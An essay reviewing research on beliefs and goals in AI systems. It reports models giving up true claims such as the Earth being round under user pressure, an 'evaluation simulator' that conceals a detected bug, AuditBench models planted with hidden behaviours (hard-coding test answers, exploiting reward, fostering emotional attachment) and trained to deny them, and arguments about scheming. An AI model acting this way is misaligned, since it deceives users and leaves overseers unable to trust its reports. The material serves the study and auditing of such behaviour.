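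### One number behind sixteen answers

Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs from a model's behaviour alone. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tried to do so in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* by testing whether a single number per case, inferred from some of a model's answers, could predict its other answers.

The cases came from three areas, with 500 in each. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a certain player was one. In the third, it judged which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

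Each case had 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, one as a number, one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a choice between five ranges. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One let the model choose its own criterion, and the remaining 12 presented four problems in three ways each. For example, the three versions of one problem asked whether to screen if the threshold is a 33.3 percent probability of disease, whether to screen if missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one, and whether to accept a bet that gains two points if the patient is sick and loses one if not. Someone who maximises expected value would say yes to all three once the probability of disease reaches one third.

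Smolin and Wilder call the hidden number *z*, which lies between 0 and 1, and interpret it as the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no prompt *j*, they assume that

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where *a*ⱼ = 1 means "yes" and logit(*p*) is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The slope *β*ⱼ determines how sharply the answer depends on the belief. Together with *α*ⱼ it also fixes the threshold, which is the belief at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. If *α*ⱼ is 1.4 and *β*ⱼ is 2, the threshold is 0.33. A belief of 0.5 then gives an 80 percent chance of "yes", and a belief of 0.2 gives a 20 percent chance. When a prompt asks for a probability as a number, the model's answers should scatter around *z* itself, which gives *z* its scale.

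The restriction to positive slopes is essential because it means that a higher *z* has to make every "yes" more likely, as a higher degree of belief should. If each prompt could have any response function, *z* could be a serial number for one of the 2¹³ = 8,192 possible patterns of thirteen yes-or-no answers, and each function could return the answer for that pattern. A model that answered at random would then fit perfectly, with no belief involved. An unrestricted alignment map works in the same way. Predicting answers that weren't used to infer *z* makes this harder, but an unrestricted *z* could still reflect habits that have nothing to do with the question, such as a preference for the first option.

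Smolin and Wilder fitted the equations on some of the cases. For each new case, they inferred *z* from the three probability reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the reports. They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored about 0.80 to 0.95, and the predictions explained about 60 to 90 percent of the variation in their answers. Scores broadly rose with general capability, and less capable models scored much lower.

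When Smolin and Wilder fitted the equations on two ways of presenting a decision and two subject areas, then tested them on the third presentation and the third area, the predictions for the best models still explained roughly 60 to 80 percent of the variation. Giving each case a second hidden number made almost no difference, and neither did allowing more flexible response functions that still rose with *z*. So they found no sign that the answers depended on two different beliefs, or on a belief and some separate inclination.

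Weaker models often treated equivalent decisions differently. Many needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to say yes when the same decision was put in other terms. They may still have had a belief about the patient. Their answers in each format rose with *z*, so a model could have used the same number throughout but converted it into decisions inconsistently. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models. When the best models were asked for a probability, that single number gave over 90 percent of the predictive performance of all their other answers combined.

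### One belief or sixteen calculations?

Interpretationists hold that having beliefs means acting in ways that beliefs predict well, so for them this is strong evidence that capable models have beliefs, at least about questions of this kind. It shows a coherent pattern, but it doesn't show that any separable part of the model carries *z*, and Smolin and Wilder don't claim that it does.

One hidden number can fit a set of results well even when they have no single common cause, as Thomson's tests demonstrated. An obvious alternative here is that the model works out the risk afresh for each prompt, using a separate mechanism each time. All 16 prompts about a patient contain the same profile, so if the mechanisms are all good, they will agree that a 70-year-old with diabetes is at higher risk than a healthy 25-year-old, and one number will fit all the answers. This could also explain why the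 fit improves with capability, since better estimates of the same risk agree more closely.

Smolin and Wilder checked whether different mechanisms picked up different facts about a patient. If they did, a decision to screen would carry some information about whether the patient had the disease even if we already knew *z*. In highly capable models, the decision carried very little extra information, less than 5 percent on their scale. This is evidence against mechanisms that rely on different facts, but it doesn't rule out 16 copies of the same calculation.

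An intervention would be more informative. Researchers could steer a model along a direction for "this patient is ill" without changing the profile, and see whether the answers change together. If the answers all depend on one variable, the logit of each "yes" should change in proportion to its slope, as in VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test. If only some of the answers changed, the model would have several estimates of the risk instead of one. Smolin and Wilder see their method as a way to specify what interpretability researchers should look for, and this experiment would be a natural way to combine their method with interpretability.

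### Choices and stated reasons

Models seem to be worse at reporting why they chose something than at reporting how likely they think something is. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models to choose between two options, each better than the other in some respect, and to name the attribute that mattered most to their choice. For example, the options could be two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability.

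They used 400 such problems to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute, and then predicted its choices on 100 new ones. An attribute's contribution to a choice is its weight multiplied by the difference between the options. For example, if safety has a weight of 1 and the options differ by one level of safety, safety contributes 1. If efficacy has a weight of 0.8 and the options differ by two levels of efficacy, efficacy contributes 1.6 and is the main reason for the choice.

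The predictions matched the models' choices 80.4 percent of the time, but the attribute given as the main reason for a choice had the largest calculated contribution only 61.0 percent of the time. Some of these mismatches mean little, because two attributes may contribute almost equally. The stated reason differed from the calculated one in 42 percent of cases in the quarter with the smallest gap between the top two attributes, compared with 11 percent in the quarter with the largest gap.

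When the attribute a model named as its reason wasn't the one with the largest calculated contribution to its choice, Freedman and Toni tested which was right by removing one attribute from the problem and asking again. Across 314 such cases, removing the attribute with the largest calculated contribution changed the choice 59.2 percent of the time, compared with 36.0 percent for the attribute the model had named. The stated reasons weren't arbitrary, though, since models almost never named the symmetry of a drug's packaging when it was one of the attributes.

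Freedman and Toni call what they found "superficial belief", a weak disposition that shows up in simple choices and that models can only partly report. But Freedman and Toni's weights describe which properties of a drug influence a model's choices, which is closer to a preference than to a belief. Their results are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's, because people, too, can often say how likely they think something is without knowing why they think so.

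### Beliefs that give way

A person who believes that the Earth is round won't usually give up that belief just because a friend asks them to. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether language models hold any beliefs this firmly in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* They chose five claims: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is not flat, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened and that Barcelona is not the capital of Spain. Over 20 turns of conversation, they pressed models to give up these claims without offering any evidence against them. In some turns they appealed to friendship or partnership, and in others they argued that the model has only statistics from its training data and so can't really know anything.

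All eight models from October 2025 gave in, usually within three to eight turns. DeepSeek Reasoner agreed that the Earth is flat after the user asked it to be "vulnerable". Eight newer models, tested in February 2026, held out longer, and some resisted the emotional appeals, but philosophical arguments still worked on them. They conceded that their confidence was only a product of training, applied this to the claim in question, and then abandoned the claim. None kept the belief while admitting that they couldn't answer the argument.

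The test is demanding. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way at a given turn if it endorsed the falsehood or declined to judge in any of the five runs. The results therefore show that a model can give way, but not how often it does. No one tested people on the same 20 turns for comparison.

A model may change what it says without changing what it believes, just as a lawyer may accept a client's innocence for the purposes of a trial without believing in it. Sokol and colleagues told the models not to treat the claim as hypothetical and excluded answers that were openly framed as pretence, but they acknowledge that a model might be humouring the user without saying so. They suggest probing the model's activations when it starts to agree with the claim. If a truth probe still marked "the Earth is flat" as false, the model would have kept its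 original belief but stopped reporting it honestly.

Instability is a matter of degree, and so is its bearing on belief. Herrmann and Levinstein left stability over time out of their four criteria. They thought that rules for how beliefs should change were much less widely accepted than rules for how beliefs should fit together at one moment, and researchers did not yet have sophisticated ways to compare a model's beliefs at different times. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds little exact coherence in models' representations, but it argues that approximate coherence is still useful and that the departures from it are worth studying. Scale alone may not remove them. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models were not more consistent just because of their size, although further training on code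 and mathematics helped. (This doesn't contradict Smolin and Wilder's trend, which was with general capability.)

### Whose belief is it?

If a model outputs "the Earth is flat" in one conversation and "the Earth is round" in a thousand others, it is unclear what holds the belief that the Earth is flat. It might be the model, meaning the fixed weights that all the conversations share. It might be an instance, which is the model together with the text of one conversation. Or it might be a persona, a character that the model plays and that can appear in many conversations.

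Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's probability estimates depend on the reasoning that precedes them. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason five times about each of 30 cases in each area without giving a number. From each piece of reasoning, they sampled five separate estimates of how likely the event was. Differences between the pieces of reasoning typically explained about half of the variation in the estimates for a single case. If beliefs belonged only to the weights, estimates that followed the same reasoning should be no more alike than estimates that followed different reasoning about the same case.

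In a related test, they inferred *z* from some answers and used it to predict others. The predictions were generally better when both sets of answers followed the same reasoning. But answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict answers that followed another, so instances of the same model have much in common. It seems most useful to describe the weights as supplying a starting opinion that each instance develops. This is roughly like a person thinking a question over on several days, except that a person usually remembers the earlier occasions.

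Researchers could run the same experiment on personas. They could have a model play a cautious doctor in many separate conversations and a reckless doctor in many others, then test whether the role explains more of the variation than the conversation does. Smolin and Wilder mention personas as possible holders of beliefs but didn't test them.

The answer affects what counts as a contradiction. An instance is incoherent if it asserts in one conversation both that the Earth is round and that it is flat, but two instances that disagree about this are no more incoherent than two people who disagree. The answer also affects what a probe for lying should detect. When a model plays a flat-earther at the user's request, nobody is lying, even though a probe may correctly indicate that the model represents "the Earth is flat" as false.

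### Can training make a model report its beliefs?

If a model has beliefs, the easiest way to learn them would be to train it to report them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that a large class of training methods can't guarantee that the model will do so. "Latent" here refers to facts that the people asking can't observe, such as a subtle bug in a program.

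They distinguish two properties that are easy to confuse. An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if it is the agent's own best guess, that is, if *y* is the value that maximises

$$\Pr\nolimits_{A}(Y = y \mid \text{what the agent observes})$$

where Pr with the subscript *A* is the probability according to the agent's own model of the world. A football referee who relies on a mistaken linesman is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that the two coincide for an agent that is capable enough and has enough information, which seems to offer a simple solution. Developers can reward correct answers to questions they are able to check, and hope that the agent stays honest on the rest.

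The impossibility result shows why this may fail. It makes these assumptions:

- The agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and every question clearly refers to one of them.
- The agent isn't mistaken about what it directly observes.
- An evaluator rewards the answers it thinks most likely to be correct. It is always right during training but would be wrong in at least one situation outside it.
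- The training method has no preference between agents that do equally well, meaning as well as possible, in the training situations.

Under these assumptions, training may produce an "evaluation simulator", an agent that gives the answer the evaluator would judge correct. For example, an agent might learn to judge whether programs work while an engineer checks its answers. As long as the engineer makes no mistakes, "say whether the program works" and "say what the engineer would conclude" lead to the same answers and rewards, so the agent's behaviour doesn't show which one it has learned. The two strategies give different answers when a program has a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. The honest agent reports the bug, while the simulator says that the program works even though it has detected the bug.

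If the engineer makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, the agent earns more reward by repeating those mistakes than by correcting them. Every agent that does as well as possible is then an evaluation simulator.

The main theorem is less sweeping than the paper's title suggests. It shows that training *may* produce a simulator, but not how likely this is. Real training methods also tend to find some agents more easily than others that perform equally well, and nobody knows whether this favours honesty. On the other hand, the assumption of shared variables makes the problem easier than it would be in reality, because a model may have beliefs about things people have no concept of. The theorem also assumes that the agent has beliefs, so it can't help to show that language models do.

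A training method that uses activations as well as answers falls outside the theorem, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability in this way. But a probe can have the same problem as the agent. Researchers train it on statements that people have labelled correctly, where "true" and "what people would judge true" are the same. Checking for coherence won't necessarily separate the two, because people's judgements are fairly coherent too. Researchers need cases where the model has learned something that people get wrong, and they need to be sure that it has learned it. They can create such cases by training a model on facts that the evaluator never sees.

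## Do networks contain goals?

Researchers can compare a model's apparent beliefs with the facts, at least on subjects where the model ought to know them. Goals aren't true or false, so researchers can't check them this way, and the same behaviour usually fits many goals. A mouse that turns left may want the cheese and believe it is on the left, or it may want to avoid the cheese and believe it is on the right. Even someone who knew the mouse's beliefs could say that it wants cheese, a snack or relief from hunger.

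### Scoring a mouse

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a numerical measure based on Dennett's view of goals. They start with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes, and predict a system's choices by assuming it tries to maximise that function. By their measure, the more these predictions improve on random guessing, the more goal-directed the system is towards that function.

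In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid and sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability. It moves towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. A perfect maximiser would never miss, so assuming perfection would make the mouse's mistakes impossible. MacDermott and colleagues therefore allow for every level of competence, and for each level they use the most random behaviour that achieves it. Here this means that

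$$\Pr(\text{towards the cheese}) = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}}$$

where *β* measures how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. If *β* is 0, it moves at random. The best fit is *β* = ln 2, which gives 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's actual moves, minus the same figure for random guessing:

$$(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) - \ln 0.5 = -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

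A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would get the same score, because *β* can be negative, though one could give that score a minus sign. An easy goal produces a lower score than a hard one. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in another small grid, the score of an agent that behaved perfectly fell, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

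The measure gives the same score to two goals that call for the same moves. If the cheese is always on the right and the mouse always goes right, "get the cheese" and "go right" both score 0.69. If the cheese is instead on the left half the time and the mouse follows it, "get the cheese" still scores 0.69 but "go right" scores 0.

The score also depends on which outcomes one considers. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing those actions, so scoring a language model against the text it writes would be pointless. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that looking inside a network might reveal which outcomes to consider, though in 2024 they considered behavioural methods more practical.

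### Cheese, a snack or this piece of cheese

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples, a mouse moves around a grid that contains no cheese. Every way of moving is equally good at getting cheese, so one can't distinguish a mouse that is looking for it from one that wanders at random. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives both mice a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest possible score in this grid, so by this measure both mice are as goal-directed as they could be.

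This objection is fairly weak. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as how much evidence of goals a set of outcomes provides, and they warn that a lack of evidence doesn't imply a lack of goals. For example, a mouse's behavior in an empty grid doesn't show whether it wants cheese, so testing for that goal requires putting cheese in the grid.

The grain problem is more serious. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, it might accept cream cheese, and it might want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. One can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to decide which conditions belong. This problem affects the measure directly, because a means can score the same as an end. If getting the cheese makes the mouse less likely to be hungry, "relieve hunger" gets the same score as "get the cheese", 0.19, because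 changing *β* makes up for any difference in the size of the benefit. More generally, MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, the system scores at least as high for the nearer outcome.

Experiments can separate many of these descriptions. One could offer cheese to a mouse that has just eaten, or replace the cheese with something else that is yellow. Nobody can run every such experiment, so some descriptions will always fit the results equally well. This makes the answer relative to a set of outcomes and situations, but not subjective. Speed is relative to a frame of reference, yet two people who agree on the frame will measure the same speed. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measurements of goal-directedness can be useful, as long as researchers state their assumptions.

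They also point out that goals become much harder to infer when agents respond to one another. If a mouse sees a rival move away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They note that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

### A thousand small classifiers

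Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether goals can be read from inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 linear networks to sort points into two classes. Each network learned one of two tasks, which differed in where the points lay. They then trained linear and non-linear probes to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. With enough networks for a reliable result, the probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can do the same job.

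Probes can fail like this even if the task is easy to recover in another way. Suppose a network multiplies a point's two coordinates by a pair of weights, adds up the results and multiplies the sum by a third weight. In task A only the first coordinate matters, and in task B only the second:

| Task | First two weights | Third weight | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 0.5 | (1, 0) |
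| A | (−2, 0) | −0.5 | (1, 0) |
| B | (0, 2) | 0.5 | (0, 1) |
| B | (0, −2) | −0.5 | (0, 1) |

The raw weights for each task average to zero, so no linear probe can separate the two tasks. Multiplying the layers together separates the tasks. A non-linear probe could learn to separate them here, but larger networks have many more equivalent arrangements. Ten hidden units can be put in more than 3.6 million orders without changing what the network does.

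The experiment therefore has little bearing on whether a planning network contains a goal. A network's weights are the same in every maze, so they can't record where the cheese is in the current one. That information has to be in the activations. Rajcic and Søgaard's probes didn't read activations, although the detector they were criticising, by Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, did. The probes also had to work across hundreds of networks, whereas an interpretability researcher usually studies one network and can learn how it stores information. And a classifier that sorts points has no target that could change from one input to the next. The result is a better argument against a detector that would find goals in the weights of any network.

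### Targets and plans

The maze network has such a target. To test how far they could redirect it, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, edited the cheese channels to mark each square of the maze in turn, and calculated how likely the network was to take the direct path there. On 13-by-13 mazes, the average probability per step was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. The edits worked less well for squares further from the path to the top right corner, so the network was still drawn to the corner. They also found that the network was more likely to reach cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they accounted for the number of steps needed to get there. Because straight-line distance is of little use for planning a route around walls, this looks more like an attraction to nearby cheese than a settled aim of getting cheese.

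Networks that play Sokoban provide better evidence of planning. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid but can't pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of its rules. The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activations than when given the board alone. The pushes they predicted usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The predictions also became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait for five moves before acting, which suggests that it used the time to improve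 its plan.

To test whether the network follows these plans, they built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the probes' "never" direction to squares on the short route and an arrow to the start of the long one. With edits to the last layer, the network took the long route in 98.8 percent of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6 percent. Random directions of similar size produced these results in 27.8 and 4.1 percent of cases, respectively.

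*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined another network of the same design and found that its plans could be read without a probe. In 59 of its 96 channels, a high activation at a square means that a box or the player will move from there in a particular direction. Erasing the values these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41.3 percent, so the larger number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

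Editing the channels for box movements changed the network's next move as intended in 86.3 percent of cases, compared with 82.5 percent for edits along the directions of earlier probes. For the player's movements, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 percent. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the earlier probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

They also saw how the network builds a plan. Its weights extend paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, a few squares at a time. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. The researchers found the same mechanisms in four more networks trained from different random starting points. Evidently, a plan can be found even if different networks store it in different channels.

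Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The network clearly contains and uses a variable for its plan, but it is less clear that it has one for its goal. The board shows where the targets are, and the tendency to push boxes onto them seems to be built into the weights that extend the paths. The preference for short routes is tacit, like the chess program's habit of bringing its queen out early. Training penalised every step, but the path channels don't record how long a path is. The network favours short paths because they usually connect a box to a target first, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two paths.

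### A language model on a grid

Arghal and colleagues looked for plans in GPT-OSS-20B, the language model whose rough map of a grid they had already decoded. Using activations recorded before the model reasoned in words, their best decoder predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Using activations from after the reasoning, it was correct 66.5 percent of the time, but this is weak evidence of planning because the model has usually settled on a move by then. Using the earlier activations, the decoder predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline here, because a route often continues in the same direction for several squares.

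Arghal and colleagues also checked whether the model's wrong moves would have been right on the map decoded from it. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 percent were right on the decoded one, which they take as evidence that many failures came from a poor map and not from a lack of goal-directedness. Overall, however, about 87 percent of the model's moves were right on the real grid and 82.5 percent on the decoded one, the opposite of what one would expect if the decoder had accurately captured the map the model was using. They suggest that the decoder lost information by choosing a single position each for the model and the goal. The fit improved when they allowed several candidate positions, but more candidates also make it easier for any move to count as right.

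The causal evidence is weak too. Patching experiments mostly failed to change the model's moves, and the researchers call the causal link an open question. So far, there is evidence that a map and a short plan can be decoded from this model, but much less evidence that it uses them than there is for the Sokoban networks.

### Preferences or habits of answering

The prompt gave GPT-OSS-20B its goal. To find goals that nobody has stated, researchers can ask a model to choose between outcomes and see whether its choices fit a single ranking. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues wrote of "emergent value systems" in AI models. But the way researchers ask the questions can itself produce a ranking.

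If a researcher asks a model to choose between A and B, A and C, and B and C, there are eight possible sets of answers, and only two are circular (such as A over B, B over C and C over A). A model that answered at random would therefore give a consistent ranking 75 percent of the time. A model that always picked the first option would also give a consistent ranking, with A first and C last. Swapping the order of the options in each pair would reveal this bias, because the model would then choose C over A.

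Two of the studies of belief also bear on whether networks contain goals. Freedman and Toni could predict most of models' new choices from earlier ones, but all their problems had much the same form. Smolin and Wilder varied the form, and this affected the strongest models least. But most of their prompts stated the threshold or the stakes, so they tested whether a model applies given preferences consistently, not whether it has its own.

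Arghal and colleagues found something closer to a preference nobody had asked for. They put a useless key in some grids. When two routes to the goal were equally short, the model took the one with the key in 67.3 percent of cases. In a different grid it picked up the key 17 percent of the time, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt called the object a key, so one could test whether the model was responding to the word by calling the object a pebble and seeing if the attraction disappeared.

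### Models with a planted secret

Researchers can create cases with a known answer by training a model to have a hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an earlier exercise, three out of four teams of human auditors discovered that a model was secretly exploiting its reward system. Its researchers built a larger test with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta language model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or trying to make users emotionally attached to it. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess to it.

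The auditor, another language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent by having another model write many pieces of text for the audited model to continue. Tools that read or changed activations helped less. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by about 4 points.

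One of these tools steered models towards honesty, but this often made them claim misalignment that they didn't have. The auditor wasted time on these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3 percent. In other cases a tool found something relevant but the auditor didn't understand it. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to tests, a sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems. The auditor then asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. The autoencoder did help with a model that opposed AI regulation. The auditor identified this opposition in 8 of 16 attempts, up from 1.

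A planted goal may be easier to find than one that emerged by itself in training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training of this kind changes a small and easily interpreted part of a model's representations, whereas a goal that emerged by itself might be more spread out. Their own results suggest that a planted goal may also be easier to find when the training data describes it. The text-continuation tool found up to 86.6 percent of the behaviours in models trained on documents, presumably because the documents described those behaviours. For models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points. A goal that nobody planted would have no such description for a tool to recover, and researchers could not be sure in advance that it existed.

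The known answer is also about behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues know that they trained a model to flatter people, but they don't know whether it contains a variable that represents wanting to flatter them. Some of the 14 behaviours, such as becoming more cheerful as a conversation goes on, are hardly goals.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) ran a more exact test in *Pando* by planting decision rules in models. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using one to four of ten listed facts. An auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, plus the output of one tool, and had to predict the rest. If a model had learned to explain its rule truthfully, asking it for the rule worked best, with 81.8 percent accuracy. If it had learned no explanation, the best tool reached 79.7 percent, compared with 75.0 percent without a tool. That tool uses gradients,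 which measure how the output responds to small changes, to estimate how much each fact contributes to the decision. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit.

The likely reason is that most of the tools detected which facts a model was reading, whether or not those facts affected its decision. The same could happen in a search for goals. A feature for AI regulation can show that a model is processing the topic, but not what it would do about it.

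### Is there a slot for the goal?

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) distinguishes two views of goals. Goal realism holds that a goal is a basic fact about a system that explains its behaviour. Goal reductionism, which Belrose and Pope defend, holds that a network learns many habits that different situations activate, and that "goal" is a label people may use to summarise the result.

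Belrose and Pope were responding to an argument about scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other goal later. Joe Carlsmith had argued that a great many goals could lead an AI to scheme, while only fairly specific ones would lead it to behave well sincerely, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would imply that networks never generalise. A network that learns addition from 992 examples could fit them and get every other sum wrong in an enormous number of ways, yet trained networks usually do well on new sums. Critics answer that networks generalise partly because people have spent decades finding methods that make them do so, and that nobody has comparable experience of preventing scheming. Carlsmith himself puts more weight on a looser version of his argument, in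 which the many possible ways to become a schemer are a reason to take scheming seriously.

Carlsmith also describes the idea that an AI has a "goal slot", separate from the machinery that achieves goals. One could change what is in the slot, and the machinery would immediately start working towards the new goal. This is the clearest form of goal realism, and it makes different predictions from reductionism:

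| Situation | Goal realism with a slot | Goal reductionism |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the stored target | The network pursues the new target as skilfully as the old one | The edit works only as far as the network's habits allow |
| The network meets something new | It keeps its goal and finds new means | It behaves as it learned to in similar situations |
| Someone wants to predict its goals | They need to look inside, because training fits many goals | They should study the behaviour that training encouraged |

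The networks in this section fall somewhere between the two. Editing the maze network's target changes where it goes, but less reliably when the new target is off its usual path. The taxi network's goal compass is closer to a slot, because setting it to a new bearing sends the taxi that way. When the cheese and the corner lie in different directions, the maze network behaves as if it had two habits and the situation determined which one it followed, which supports reductionism. But nobody could have predicted this from its training, where both habits always led the same way. Belrose and Pope accept that it is an open question which learned patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

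They expect slots to be rare because a network that could pursue any goal would have to keep information irrelevant to its current one, and it couldn't take shortcuts that work only for that goal. This is plausible for a network with a single task. It is less convincing for systems that have to follow many different instructions, since training rewards them for being easy to redirect.

Belrose and Pope also argue that demanding an exact inner goal leads to absurd conclusions. Jerry Fodor pointed out that a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at black dots will catch the same number of flies if the dots are usually flies. He concluded that natural selection can't explain what frogs aim at. Belrose and Pope reply that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and that there is no further fact about the frog's true target. They may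 be right about frogs, but the difference matters when a frog is released among black pellets, because a frog that aims at black dots would snap at them and a frog that aims at flies would not. The maze network was in much the same position once the cheese had moved.

Belrose and Pope's strongest example is a hospital planning system. A language model proposes many plans for operations, and a classifier estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The system has an explicit inner objective, because it picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If it considered an enormous number of plans, it would probably choose one that exploits the classifier's errors, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. It would not blackmail the hospital to prevent lawsuits. Belrose and Pope conclude that an inner objective may have little to do with the goals that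 best describe a system's behaviour.

The example shows that "avoid lawsuits" is a bad name for the system's objective, which is to minimise the classifier's estimate. The objective still matters, because someone who knew it could predict the endless cleaning. Replacing the classifier with one that estimates costs would change which plans the system picks, even if the language model stayed the same. The classifier is therefore a separable part that encodes an objective, even though the system as a whole has no goal concerning lawsuits.
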